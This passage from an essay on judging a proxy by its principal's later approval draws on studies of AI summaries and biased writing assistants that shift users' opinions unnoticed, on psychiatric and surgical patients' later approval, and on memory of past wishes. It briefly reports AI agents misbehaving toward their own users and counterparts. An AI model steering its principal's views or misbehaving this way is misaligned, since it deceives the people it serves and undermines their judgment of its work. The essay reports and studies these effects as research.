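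Ten of the 12 participants later strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But when people and agents separately answered a new set of scenarios, some agents took the same side as their owners throughout and others hardly ever did. The agents expressed strong views more often than their owners and never chose the neutral option, which their owners sometimes did. One scenario involved a proposal to charge electric cars more slowly when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on it, the agent was for the proposal and the owner against.

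Some participants moved towards their agents' views during the interview. One had objected to automated control of household appliances but, after reading the agent's answer, decided that the real objection was to control by outside companies and that smart controls would be fine. Another thought a discount tariff for poorer households should depend on when they used power, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer stressed how hard it might be for such households to change their habits, and the participant concluded that it had captured "everything that I would want". Fell describes three ways to reach agreement: the agent can move towards the person, the person towards the agent, or both towards each other. A rating at the end doesn't distinguish between them.

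The later survey can't simply serve as the standard for judging the ratings. Fell warns that people's views on unfamiliar subjects change too easily for it to supply a stable "ground truth". In the interview, for example, one participant opposed a discount tariff for poorer households, so the agent's description was changed to say so. In the survey, the agent opposed a proposal that included such a tariff, but the participant was now neutral. Whether the agent was wrong depends on which of the participant's two answers counts.

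The high ratings have possible explanations other than influence. Participants had mostly seen the agents do well, because the interview gave them a chance to fix poor answers, and they never saw the results of the later comparison. Fell also suggests that they may have been proud of something they had helped to make, or have found vague statements uncannily personal, as people do with horoscopes. With 12 people and no comparison group, the study can't show how much each of these contributed, or how much an agent changes its owner's mind. Measuring that change would require randomly assigning people to see an AI system's text or not.

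### Summaries and suggestions that change opinions

A principal who comes home to 200 decisions may well ask an AI model for a summary. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 reviews of electronic goods, and used another model to classify the tone of each original and summary. The tone changed in about 22 percent of cases. It was rarely reversed; more often, a summary of a positive review or a critical interview came out neutral. About 6 percent of the summaries also gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. The models were fairly small or are now old, so current ones may do better, and nobody tested how the changes affected readers.

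Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on disputed health questions. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, some had one stressing harms, and some had none. Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation, compared with no summary. Summaries stressing harms also changed people's intentions and policy support, by slightly less. Summaries stressing benefits had no clear effect on either, but they changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the subject and among those who trusted AI. A returning principal often knows little about what happened while she was away, and she presumably trusts her proxy, since she left him in charge.

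People may be influenced even more when they help to write the text. In two experiments with 2,582 people, Mor Naaman of Cornell University and colleagues asked participants for short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote with an AI assistant that suggested endings for their sentences and was instructed to favour one side. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, these participants ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote without it. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions shifted towards its position. About three quarters of all participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

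*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, the researchers' summary, adds that the same suggestions had less effect when people only read them as ordinary text. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. It would therefore be unwise to let an AI proxy help the principal write her review of its work, even with a disclaimer. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, an informal sealed answer.

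In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré, Naaman and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased AI assistant, replaying each session as they talked, and analysed records of 1,291 sessions from an earlier experiment. Writers tended to read each suggestion and ask themselves whether they agreed with it, instead of working out what they thought. They took an average of 31 percent of their text from the AI but saved only about 7.5 percent of their time. They also covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone. One writer found the suggestions so wrong that he or she wanted to argue back, but that still meant writing about the AI's topic.

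The writers felt in control because they could always delete suggestions they had accepted. One denied having been influenced, since they had rejected some suggestions. Another noticed the change and didn't mind: "I have deviated from my original neutral stance, but I was fine with it." If this writer were a principal, a scorer would record an approval, even though the writer's original stance was different.

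These experiments show that AI text can change people's opinions without their noticing. They don't show how often ordinary assistants do this, because the researchers had given the AI a side to take. The researchers also measured opinions on public questions soon after people had seen the text, and a principal's views on her own lawn may be firmer.

### Influence a principal would welcome

Many people want an assistant who will change them. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the purpose of an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot, so banning all influence would be too strict. They also observe that their mathematics can't distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe a situation where the influence seems acceptable. For example, they could describe Bob hating piano practice until he can play, and then loving it.

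Kanwal and Tran go further, arguing that people form their preferences by dealing with the world, including its tools and institutions, so no one has untouched preferences for an AI system to leave alone. They instead propose criteria for an acceptable change: it should fit with the person's other values, survive her own reflection, rest on good information, stay within limits that prevent manipulation, and leave her more able to act for herself. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly separates "legitimate" changes of preference, such as those that come from thinking over all the information, from "illegitimate" ones that a designer might want to ignore.

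The principal can't settle the matter by reflecting on it, since the converted Bob might think hard about conspiracy theories and endorse them. It is more useful to look at how the change came about. The principal would stop approving of the accountant if she saw the two reviews, so her approval rests on poor information. She would probably still like jazz after learning how the agent picked the music, if it was simply responding to what she seemed to enjoy. If it played jazz because the streaming company pays less for it, and nobody told her, she would have good reason to feel manipulated even though she enjoys the music just as much. The rail pass involved no deception, but it left her with fewer ways to get to work.

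Even influence that passes all these tests doesn't make the proxy's earlier judgment accurate, as with the Italian lessons that the principal came to love. A proxy should therefore get separate marks for teaching and for predicting. The exception is a principal who wanted to be changed. Suppose she wrote in June, before giving the agent any control over her music, that she was bored with her records and hoped to come home liking something new. Then playing her unfamiliar music was what she wanted at the time, and the scorer can base that conclusion on her note rather than on how much she enjoys jazz in September.

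## What patients say when they regain the ability to decide

Some patients lose the ability to decide about their own treatment and later regain it, which makes them real examples of the returning principal. A patient has this ability, which doctors call capacity, if she can understand the treatment on offer, see how it applies to her, weigh it up and communicate a choice. While she lacks it, her doctors or relatives decide for her. Researchers have asked thousands of such patients afterwards whether they approve of those decisions.

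Most of these patients were in psychiatric hospitals, and many had refused to go. Unlike the principal with the grey sofa, who had expressed no wish about it before it arrived, a patient who fought her admission had made her wish clear, and her doctors overrode it. If she later approves, she contradicts her earlier refusal, and a scorer has to decide whether that refusal was what she wanted or a symptom of her illness.

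### The "thank you" theory

Alan Stone, a psychiatrist who taught law and medicine at Harvard, gave the best-known argument for relying on such approval in a 1975 book. *Mental Health and Law*, Peele's (1976) review of that book, describes Stone's criterion for acceptable commitment as whether a former patient who has recovered his rationality would say, "Thank you for incarcerating and treating me against my will." Stone thought doctors could count on thanks only under certain conditions, including an assurance that the treatment worked.

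Robitscher, a psychiatrist and lawyer who also reviewed the book, quotes Stone's test, which is whether a reasonable man, given the patient's illness and suffering, would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with a known range of results. Patients' later opinions are not part of it. A patient might never forgive being given treatment that a reasonable person would have accepted, or might be thankful for treatment that a reasonable person would have refused but that happened to work. Surveys of former patients can measure only whether they are thankful, not whether their treatment met Stone's test.

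*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* tested whether patients are later grateful for having been hospitalized. The researchers interviewed 433 patients within two days of their admission to psychiatric hospitals in Pennsylvania and Virginia, and interviewed 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of the 64 who had said on admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 said afterwards that they had needed it. Of the 198 who had said they did need it, only nine changed their minds. If patients had merely answered inconsistently, roughly as many should have moved each way.

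But looking back, these patients felt just as coerced as they had on admission, and no better about how it had happened. Only 20 of the 45 patients who had felt coerced changed their minds, compared with 13 of the 18 who had not. The researchers concluded that "thank you" is a misleading name, because someone can accept that she needed the hospital and still resent the people who forced her into it.

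The psychiatrist Dinah Miller has a different objection, about how the theory affects doctors. In *Cultivating Thoughtfulness in Involuntary Care*, Miller contrasts a doctor who hopes patients will later appreciate what was done with one who starts from the possibility that it will distress them for years. Miller suggests that the second doctor will approach the use of force differently.

### Approval in ten European countries

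The largest survey comes from a project that recruited involuntary patients between 2003 and 2005. *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed its data on 2,030 patients in ten countries. Three months after admission, researchers interviewed 1,353 of them and asked them to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Ratings above 5 counted as approval, and 847 patients (62.6 percent) approved by that definition. The other 506 include everyone who chose exactly 5, so some of them were neutral.

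Of the patients whom staff had medicated by force, 57.7 percent approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 percent of the rest. The difference remained after McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted for sex, diagnosis, symptoms and country. They found no such difference for seclusion, but staff had secluded so few patients that the study could easily have missed one. If forced medication itself lowered approval, patients asked about their admission were partly judging how staff treated them afterwards.

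The project's researchers interviewed only 66.7 percent of the 2,030 patients, leaving 677 whose views nobody knows. If all of those disapproved, the approval rate for the whole sample would be 847 out of 2,030, or 41.7 percent. If they all approved, it would be 1,524 out of 2,030, or 75.1 percent. In general, if a share r of the sample answers and a share a of those approve, the rate for everyone lies between

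ra and ra + (1 − r).

The two limits differ by 1 − r, the share of patients who didn't answer. A larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow this gap.

These limits describe only patients who had agreed to take part, about 48 percent of those eligible. For everyone eligible, the same arithmetic puts the share who come to approve between 20 and 88 percent. The true figure is probably far from both ends, but the survey alone can't show that most involuntary patients come to approve.

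### Other questions, other answers

*Coercion in psychiatric care* (Shah and Basu, 2010) cites a review of earlier studies in which 33 to 81 percent of patients, depending on the study, later considered their admission justified or their treatment beneficial. Part of that range comes from differences in what patients were asked, since someone can benefit from an admission that was not justified.

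Asking the same patients several questions shows this more directly. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Shah and Basu also describe a study in which 51 percent of committed patients said at follow-up that they had been violated as a person.

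Some patients give a mixed answer even to a single question, and a yes-or-no survey has to count them on one side or the other. In interviews by Katsakou and colleagues, former patients with mixed views thought they had needed treatment urgently and that hospital had prevented further harm. But they also thought that help in the community or a shorter, voluntary stay might have been enough.

Timing may also matter. Edelsohn and Hiday, in *Civil Commitment*, criticised earlier researchers for questioning patients who were still in hospital and perhaps not free to speak. They instead telephoned 187 people in North Carolina six months after a court hearing on whether to commit them. Sixty-six remembered thinking at the time that they should be in hospital, and 101 thought so now. But both figures come from the same phone call, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people are poor at recalling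 what they used to think.

Approval may be even lower a year after admission. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, cites English research in which only 40 percent of the involuntary patients interviewed after a year considered their admission justified. The English researchers had lost touch with about half of the people they first interviewed, so this doesn't establish that approval fades.

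### Patients who regained capacity

None of these surveys checked whether the patients had recovered the ability to judge, but researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London did. They identified 115 patients who lacked capacity on admission and re-interviewed 94 of them at discharge or after a month, whichever came first. They tested each patient's capacity again, then asked whether the right decisions had been made on his or her behalf.

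Of the 35 patients who had regained capacity, 29 (83 percent) said yes. Shah and Basu note that patients admitted against their will approved about as often as the others. Of the 59 who had not regained capacity, 49 could answer the question, and 20 of those (41 percent) said yes. Across both groups, 49 of 84 (58 percent) approved, which is close to the European figure.

The 83 percent figure is the best evidence for Stone's theory, because the patient he imagines gives thanks after recovering his rationality. But it leaves out everyone who didn't recover within about a month, and those patients had the most reason to think the treatment had failed. Vincens Pons, Salvador‐Carulla and colleagues (2020), in *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, misquote it as the share of patients who regained capacity, which was 37 percent.

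The test of capacity may also partly select for patients who agree with their doctors. To pass it, a patient has to appreciate that the information about her illness and its treatment applies to her. Vincens Pons and colleagues report that insight, roughly a patient's recognition that she is ill and needs treatment, was the best guide to whether she had capacity. A patient who still insists that nothing was ever wrong with her is therefore likely to fail the test, and likely to think her doctors were wrong to admit her. The Maudsley researchers tested capacity before asking for the verdict so that the verdict couldn't influence the test, but this doesn't make the two independent. Someone scoring a proxy would have the same problem if he counted only the verdicts of principals who had "come to see the situation clearly".

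### Surgery for brain haemorrhage

Unlike psychiatric patients, who can often say no, someone with a severe brain haemorrhage may be unable to say anything. At the university hospital in Göttingen, surgeons treated 312 such patients by dissolving the clot with a drug, a less invasive operation than opening the skull. On average almost six years later, Schwiddessen, Malinova and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage*, asked by telephone whether the patients would, looking back, have consented to the operation.

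Of the 58 people who answered, 52 (89.7 percent) said yes. All 27 patients who answered for themselves said yes. Relatives answered for the other 31, and 25 (about 81 percent) said yes, but their approval is one proxy's opinion of another proxy's decision.

Schwiddessen and colleagues emphasise that 19 of the 25 patients with a poor outcome would have consented. But poor outcomes included death, and 14 of the 25 patients had died. Relatives of 11 of those 14 said yes. Among the 11 patients who were alive but severely disabled, the answer was yes for eight. This is encouraging, but 11 is a very small number of patients on which to base a claim about how people view life with a severe disability.

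### The patients who cannot answer

After 312 operations, only 27 patients gave a verdict themselves. Ninety-eight patients died in hospital and doctors moved ten to palliative care. Of the remaining 204, another 100 had died by the time of the survey and 24 could not be traced. Of the 80 known to be alive, 33 did not take part, either in person or through a relative.

The table below gives the limits for four of the surveys, calculated in the same way as for the European one. The Maudsley row includes patients who did not regain capacity. The North Carolina row starts from the 587 people who had agreed to a follow-up and were living outside institutions.

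| Survey | Sample | Answered | Approved, of those who answered | If all others disapproved | If all others approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten European countries | 2,030 | 1,353 | 63% | 42% | 75% |
| Maudsley Hospital | 115 | 84 | 58% | 43% | 70% |
| North Carolina | 587 | 173 | 58% | 17% | 88% |
| Göttingen surgery | 312 | 58 | 90% | 17% | 98% |

The Göttingen survey has the highest approval rate and the greatest limitations. About 84 of the 141 survivors who were not in its follow-up had since died, compared with 16 of the 63 patients who were. The two groups had looked similar when they entered and left hospital, and Schwiddessen and colleagues found no significant differences between them in age, severity of the bleed or treatment. Researchers often use such comparisons to try to show that missing people don't matter, but this one did not reveal the difference in later deaths.

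In North Carolina, the sample of 587 already excluded 98 people who were back in hospital at six months and 17 who were in jail or prison. Many of the others had no working phone. Nobody asked people in these situations what they thought of what the court and the doctors did for them, and their opinion may well be lower.

Whether to count patients who died depends on whether the score compares the surgeons' decisions with patients' wishes before the haemorrhage or after recovery. A patient who died before regaining the ability to decide has no later wishes, so a score based on those wishes has to exclude her, and anyone reporting it should disclose the exclusion. She did have wishes before the haemorrhage, which the surgeon's decision either matched or didn't. If the score is meant to measure agreement with those earlier wishes, excluding her could make the surgeons look much better or much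 worse than they were.

Missing replies can distort approval rates outside medicine too. Suppose an agency that supplies household assistants surveys 100 former clients, and 54 of the 60 who reply approve of what their assistant did. The agency can advertise 90 percent approval, but the rate among all 100 could be from 54 to 94 percent. The 40 who did not reply probably include the clients who angrily dismissed their assistant.

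### Why a patient might approve

A high approval rate might mean that doctors did what their patients had wanted all along. This is plausible even for some patients who were admitted involuntarily. In the Norwegian study, nearly a third of involuntary patients said after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. If such a patient approves three months later, she hasn't changed her mind. The European survey didn't separate these patients from those who had objected, so its 62.6 percent approval rate is not the share who changed their minds. The American researchers did ask patients on admission, but they warn that some who said no may have been more ambivalent than they let on while people were pressing them to go in.

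Stone's explanation is that treatment restores the patient's judgment, and she then sees that her refusal came from her illness. The Maudsley results fit this, as does the South African finding that patients with good insight were more likely to be pleased. *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment* (Linstow and Urfer-Parnas, 2025) reports that nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, interviewed at discharge, did not think they had been psychotic, and that none considered the admission wholly necessary. On Stone's account, their judgment had not yet returned. The patients told the interviewers that they had been angry or stressed, and they might reply that their doctors were mistaken. The interviews do not establish which explanation is correct.

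Patients who have recovered also know that the treatment worked, so outcome bias would produce much the same results. *Endorsement of personal benefit of outpatient commitment* (2003) studied people under court orders to accept treatment while living at home. Most did not think the order had benefited them, but those who had done well were about twice as likely as the others to think it had. In Göttingen, all 33 patients with a good outcome would have consented. To separate better judgment from a better outcome, a study would need patients who regained capacity although the treatment had failed, and such patients are rare.

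With surgery, the main alternative explanation for a patient's approval is adaptation to disability. Someone in good health may be sure that she would rather die than live with a severe disability, then become disabled and find that her life is still worth living. Patients in Göttingen who answered for themselves rated their quality of life at 64 out of 100 on average, while relatives answering for other patients gave an average of 39. But the relatives were describing older and more disabled patients, some of whom had died, so the gap is not good evidence that outsiders underestimate life with a disability. To detect adaptation, researchers would need to know what the same people had wanted before the haemorrhage, and Schwiddessen and colleagues interviewed them only once, years after it.

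A patient who has adapted to the outcome of her proxy's decision isn't mistaken to approve of it, but her approval doesn't show what she would have chosen beforehand.

Finally, patients may say yes because they fear the consequences of saying no or find it hard to say. At the Maudsley, some may have thought that the right answer would get them home sooner, although the interviewer stressed that he was independent of their doctors. In the European survey, 152 of the 1,353 patients were still in hospital. The surgical patients had nothing to fear from the hospital after six years, but for them saying no comes close to saying that they wish they had been left to die, which is hard to tell a stranger on the telephone. It may be even harder for a spouse to say this about their partner.

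The American study tested this kind of explanation most thoroughly. Its researchers spoke to patients after discharge, promised confidentiality and were not part of the clinical staff. They also reasoned that if patients were being polite, or were in a better mood, all their answers about the admission should have become more favourable. Only the answers about needing hospital did, while reports of pressure, unfairness and coercion stayed the same.

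A scorer can use the same method by asking the principal whether she approves of her assistant's decisions and how clearly he kept the accounts, once before she has settled back in and again a month later. If the accounts haven't changed but her opinion of them has risen as much as her approval of his decisions, she has probably just become more generous.

### Approval as a moral reason

Later approval may help to justify what doctors did, even if it can't show that they read a patient's wishes correctly. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* quotes an argument from Alan Wertheimer that avoids the usual problem with consent given afterwards. In Wertheimer's view, later approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. But if a reasonable number of patients come to approve, that suggests doctors were right not to give such refusals too much weight in the first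 place, and the approval of past patients is then evidence for a policy towards future ones.

A survey can't settle what number is reasonable, because that is a moral question. Of the involuntary patients in the American study who had denied needing to be in hospital, 61 percent still denied it afterwards. Someone who thinks it is a grave wrong to lock up a person who will never agree to it will find that figure too high, particularly since doctors can't tell on admission which patients will change their minds. Someone more worried about leaving people untreated may accept it.

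Disapproval also carries moral weight, often more than approval does. A patient who has recovered, knows that the treatment helped and still says it was wrong has resisted most of the influences that lead patients to approve. If most such patients objected, it would be hard to keep defending the practice as being for their sake. Similarly, the lower approval after forced medication gives staff a reason to look for gentler methods, even with patients who did need to be in hospital.

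Former patients can also say what they want done next time, and doctors can act on those wishes. In Edelsohn and Hiday's survey, 114 of the 187 people said they would want to be committed if they became sick and dangerous again, while 39 said they would not.

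## Recording wishes before and during the absence

A former patient who says what she wants next time states her wishes before anyone acts on them, so the results can't influence her answer. A principal can do the same in June. If she doesn't, the scorer can only ask her in September what she used to want, and people are often wrong about their past wishes without realising it.

### False memories of earlier wishes

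In *False Memories for End-of-Life Decisions* (2008), Stefanie Sharman, Peter Ditto, Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues asked 401 people over 65 which treatments they would want to keep them alive if they were seriously ill. A year later, they repeated the questions and asked people to recall their first answers. According to New University's *Study Challenges Validity of End-of-Life Treatment Decisions* (2008), about a third had changed their minds about treatments such as resuscitation and tube feeding, and 75 percent of these people falsely remembered their new views as the original ones. Among potential surrogates, who might one day have to decide for them, 86 percent made the same kind of mistake.

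About 33 of every 100 people gave a different answer the second time, and only about eight of those 33 knew their answer had changed. Some of the others may have been undecided all along, but they were still wrong about what they had said the first time.

These mistakes make the proxy seem more accurate than he was whenever the principal has come to like his decisions. If she has grown to like the grey sofa, she will probably remember wanting grey in June. Asking what she wanted then may therefore get much the same answer as asking whether she approves now, and her sister's memory is not a reliable check on hers.

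Opinions on public events show a similar pattern. Sprengholz, Henkel and colleagues studied 10,776 people in 11 countries for *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased*. People's memories of their earlier trust in institutions and sense of risk depended strongly on their current views. According to CIDRAP's *Partial recall*, the researchers surveyed participants in 2020 or early 2021, then about two years later asked them to recall their answers and offered them money for better recall.

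Memory does not always move towards the present, so a scorer cannot correct for it by assuming that it does. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues, 2026), 243 American voters recorded their expectations shortly before the 2024 presidential election and recalled them afterwards. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, and Trump voters a fairer one, as their feelings about the result would suggest. But Harris voters also remembered being more optimistic than they had been, and Trump voters less.

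*Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy*, a 2025 study of working from home, found that people misremembered how productive they had been but had a fairly reliable sense of whether they had become more or less productive. It gives the example of someone who rated their productivity at 8 out of 10 in June and later recalls a 6, yet correctly remembers that it had fallen since March. A scorer with no record might therefore do better to ask a principal whether she became keener on travel over the summer than to ask how keen she was in June.

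Asking afterwards also seems to hide mismatches. *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making* compares studies that asked patients how much say they wanted in a medical decision, 12 of which asked before the decision and 37 afterwards. Those that asked afterwards found fewer mismatches between the role patients wanted and the role they felt they had played, and more patients who preferred a passive role. The two groups of studies had different patients, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Still, a principal who enjoyed her summer away could easily decide afterwards that she had never wanted to be consulted.

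### Moods, missing details and invented reasons

In *Current negative mood encourages changes in end-of-life treatment decisions*, Sharman (2010) put people into a good or bad mood and had them choose treatments for imagined illnesses. Four weeks later, Sharman put them into the same mood or the opposite one and asked them to choose again and recall their first choices. People in a bad mood at the second session changed more of their decisions and misremembered more of their earlier ones. A principal who returns to upsetting news, such as a collapsed bedroom ceiling, should probably leave the review for another day.

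A principal's mood can affect what she records as well as what she remembers. Ditto told *New University* that people want life-extending treatment less just after a hospital stay, then want it more again after three or four months. A principal should therefore record her wishes on several ordinary days, not all on the night before her flight.

The principal may also forget what she was choosing between. García-Bajos and Migueles (2018), in *Memory of Medical Scenarios for End-of-Life Support Preferences*, tested 36 psychology students' memory of six medical scenarios, immediately and again a month later. After a month the students recalled less and made more errors, often adding details that fitted what they knew about such illnesses. In a recognition test, they accepted false details about as often as true ones and were fairly confident about both. Their treatment preferences hardly changed.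 A principal with equally steady wishes could still remember the wrong price or deadline, so the record has to include the details of the case as well as her answer.

The record should include the principal's reasons as well as her wishes. *A scoping review of the potential for chart stimulated recall* covers studies in which researchers interview doctors about past decisions with the patient's chart in front of them. Doctors who can't remember what they were thinking still tend to give a plausible explanation. In one study, the charts were at most two weeks old, but the researchers still had to drop several because the doctors couldn't recall whether they had discussed screening with the patient. The principal returns after three months, so she may have even more trouble remembering her reasons.

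### Making a sealed answer

The principal or the scorer can find cases for the principal's sealed answers by going through last summer's calendar, inbox and bank statements, sorting the decisions into kinds, and drawing some of each kind at random. If the principal picks cases that come to mind, she will probably pick memorable ones.

Suppose last summer brought 120 bills, 50 invitations, 20 callers and 10 repairs. Taking ten cases of each kind gives 40 cards. Repairs are then a quarter of the cards but only a twentieth of the decisions, so the scorer should keep the original counts and weight the results by them. Whoever writes the cards should also change the details, since the assistant may remember her decisions from last year and she may remember how they turned out.

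Each card should state the facts the proxy will have, and she should base her answer on them. Here is a card she might have filled in before the Lisbon invitation arrived.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A society abroad invites me to give a talk in October. It pays for flights and offers a $500 fee. |
| What the assistant will know | My calendar, and my instruction not to book autumn travel |
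| Choice | Decline |
| Strength | Moderate. I would go for $2,000. |
| Conditions | Accept if I have close family in the city |
| Reason | I want my weekends at home |
| Date | 9 June |

The condition makes this card much more useful than a bare "decline". The principal's sister moved to Lisbon, so the card calls for accepting given what the principal knew, but declining given what the assistant knew. A scorer can apply whichever standard was agreed in June without asking the principal to remember anything.

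The strength of each preference matters because she will care very little about some of the cases. "Either is fine" should be an allowed answer. Otherwise, if she names one brand of dishwasher tablets without caring which she gets, the scorer will count a mismatch when the assistant picks the other.

English law has a strict version of such a card for people who want to refuse life-prolonging treatment. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, lists the requirements for a valid Advance Decision. An adult with the capacity to decide must specify in writing which treatments she refuses and in what circumstances, and state that the refusal applies even if it shortens her life. She and a witness must both sign it, and she must sign in the witness's presence. The "even if" wording would be useful on other cards too, because a scorer who reads "No travel, even if the fee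 is large" can tell that the principal considered the obvious exception and rejected it.

The witness can be a friend who dates the cards and keeps them. For a computer file, she can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which will no longer match if anyone edits the file. She should add some random text to the file first, because otherwise anyone who knows the answer is either "accept" or "decline" could calculate both codes and see which one matches.

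If she changes her mind before leaving, she should add a new dated card and keep the old one. She may not remember the change. *Patients’ choices regarding online access to laboratory, radiology and pathology test results* describes four patients who had changed how soon a hospital website showed them their results and couldn't recall doing it. Cards also go out of date. Blank reports in *Study questions accuracy of our memory, living wills* that Ditto and Loftus thought living wills should have an "expiration date". A principal who is away for two years should answer some of her cards again.

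The assistant might do a better job if he could read the cards, so she can split them at random, give him half as guidance and seal the rest. She should answer all the cards before writing her general instructions, because once she has written "no autumn travel" she may feel obliged to make every answer consistent with it.

### Decisions nobody foresaw

Last summer's records contain few surprises like those this summer will bring. Before she leaves, someone who knows the household could write ten unlikely cases for her to answer, such as a neighbour offering her a spaniel. The assistant can answer the same cases separately. Even if none of them happens, comparing his answers with hers will give some idea of how well he predicts her wishes when he has no precedent to follow.

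The alternative is to ask her during the absence. A friend who can see the assistant's decisions as they arise could pick ten of the 200 at random, send her the facts before anyone knows the outcome, and keep her replies from the assistant. These replies come closer to what she would have chosen at the time than anything written in June, but asking for them interrupts her.

Contact is easiest to justify when it also improves the decision. Suppose there is a one in three chance that the assistant will get a repair wrong, the mistake would cost her $600, and she would pay $50 to avoid being disturbed. If she would reliably choose correctly, consulting her saves $200 on average, well above the $50. For a restaurant booking with the same chance of a mistake that costs $30, it saves only $10 and isn't worth disturbing her. But a decision she makes herself doesn't test the assistant unless he has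 first written down what he would have done, so he should do this before every such call.

Contacting her only to score his accuracy needs a different justification. If she may let him manage her investments next year, a few messages about investments this summer are worth the interruption. If no decision depends on the score, no one should disturb her for it.

Frequent contact may also change the proxy's behaviour. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares AI agents that negotiated from fixed instructions with agents whose users stayed involved. The agents with involved users negotiated more aggressively and got better payouts on average, but they also misbehaved more towards both their own users and the other side. A score from a summer of daily calls may therefore not predict how the proxy would do in a summer without them. This is another reason to have a friend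 send the questions without telling the assistant which decisions are in the sample.

### Written instructions and past choices

Most principals leave instructions, and most also leave years of past decisions that a proxy could study. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two as guides for an AI agent. Their 267 American participants each chose between two lotteries 13 times. Participants could see those choices while they wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them, and they then made 13 similar new choices themselves. Ellis and Huang paid out one decision at random, which could be the participant's own or an agent's, so participants had a reason to choose honestly and write clearly.

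One agent received the participant's first 13 choices and another received the instructions. Both ran on the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 and had to predict the new choices. Participants didn't know that these choices would serve as the benchmark. Knowing this might have tempted them to stick to what they had written.

| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
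| Two choices on easy questions | 68% |
| The participant's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices on harder questions were about as useful as the written instructions. Easy questions were less informative, presumably because one lottery was clearly better and nearly everyone chose it. Sealed cards are also less informative when any sensible person would agree on the case, because the assistant can then answer correctly by being sensible, without knowing the principal.

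Ellis and Huang think that past choices did better mainly because people struggle to put their preferences into words. Instructions that Claude wrote from the same information predicted almost as well as the choices themselves. They were also much longer, averaging 1,546 characters against 239. But when another model, GPT-5.4, both wrote the instructions and followed them, the match rate was only 71 percent, so having an AI model write the instructions does not guarantee better results.

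The gap was largest for people whose choices departed most from expected utility theory, which ranks lotteries by the average utility of their prizes. Suppose someone can have a small prize for certain or an 80 percent chance of a large one. A second choice divides both chances by four, offering a 25 percent chance of the small prize or a 20 percent chance of the large one. If u is utility and winning nothing counts as zero, then u(small) > 0.8 × u(large) implies 0.25 × u(small) > 0.2 × u(large). Anyone who takes the small prize the first time should therefore choose it again, but many people switch. Each such departure was associated with a drop in the match rate of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that such preferences are more complicated, and that people can act on them more easily than they can describe them.

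Instructions still worked better for 28 percent of participants, while choices worked better for 46 percent and the rest tied. Excluding ties, 56 percent delegated to the agent that predicted them better, which was not significantly better than chance. So a principal's opinion of which record represents her best is weak evidence, and a scorer should test both records against her sealed answers.

*Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) also supports using past choices. An AI model predicted customers' later choices from their earlier ones. It generally did better when given more earlier choices, and worse when given the same fixed set of choices for every customer.

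A record of past choices suited Ellis and Huang's experiment, where the odds were on the screen and the new questions were mostly slight variations on the old. Household decisions are less clear-cut and less repetitive. Past choices also can't show that the principal wants to change. If she accepted every invitation last year and is now exhausted, the assistant can learn to stop only from her instructions. She should specify whether he follows her instructions or her past choices when they conflict, especially if he is an AI agent. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both records and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent.

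### Vague instructions and leading questions

Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent follows the instruction and books one with an extremely long layover, but nobody can tell from the instruction whether the traveller would have paid more to avoid the wait. A scorer can catch this sort of problem in June by giving the principal's instructions and a few cases to two people who don't know her. If they disagree about what the instructions require, the principal should rewrite them.

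General statements of values are especially hard to score. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI system's replies mattered to them and then rated replies from 21 models. Their stated priorities were of little use in predicting which measurable features they rewarded. Specific requests were more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length in their ratings. An instruction such as "Keep emails under 100 words" is therefore likely to be a better record of someone's wishes than "I value brevity".

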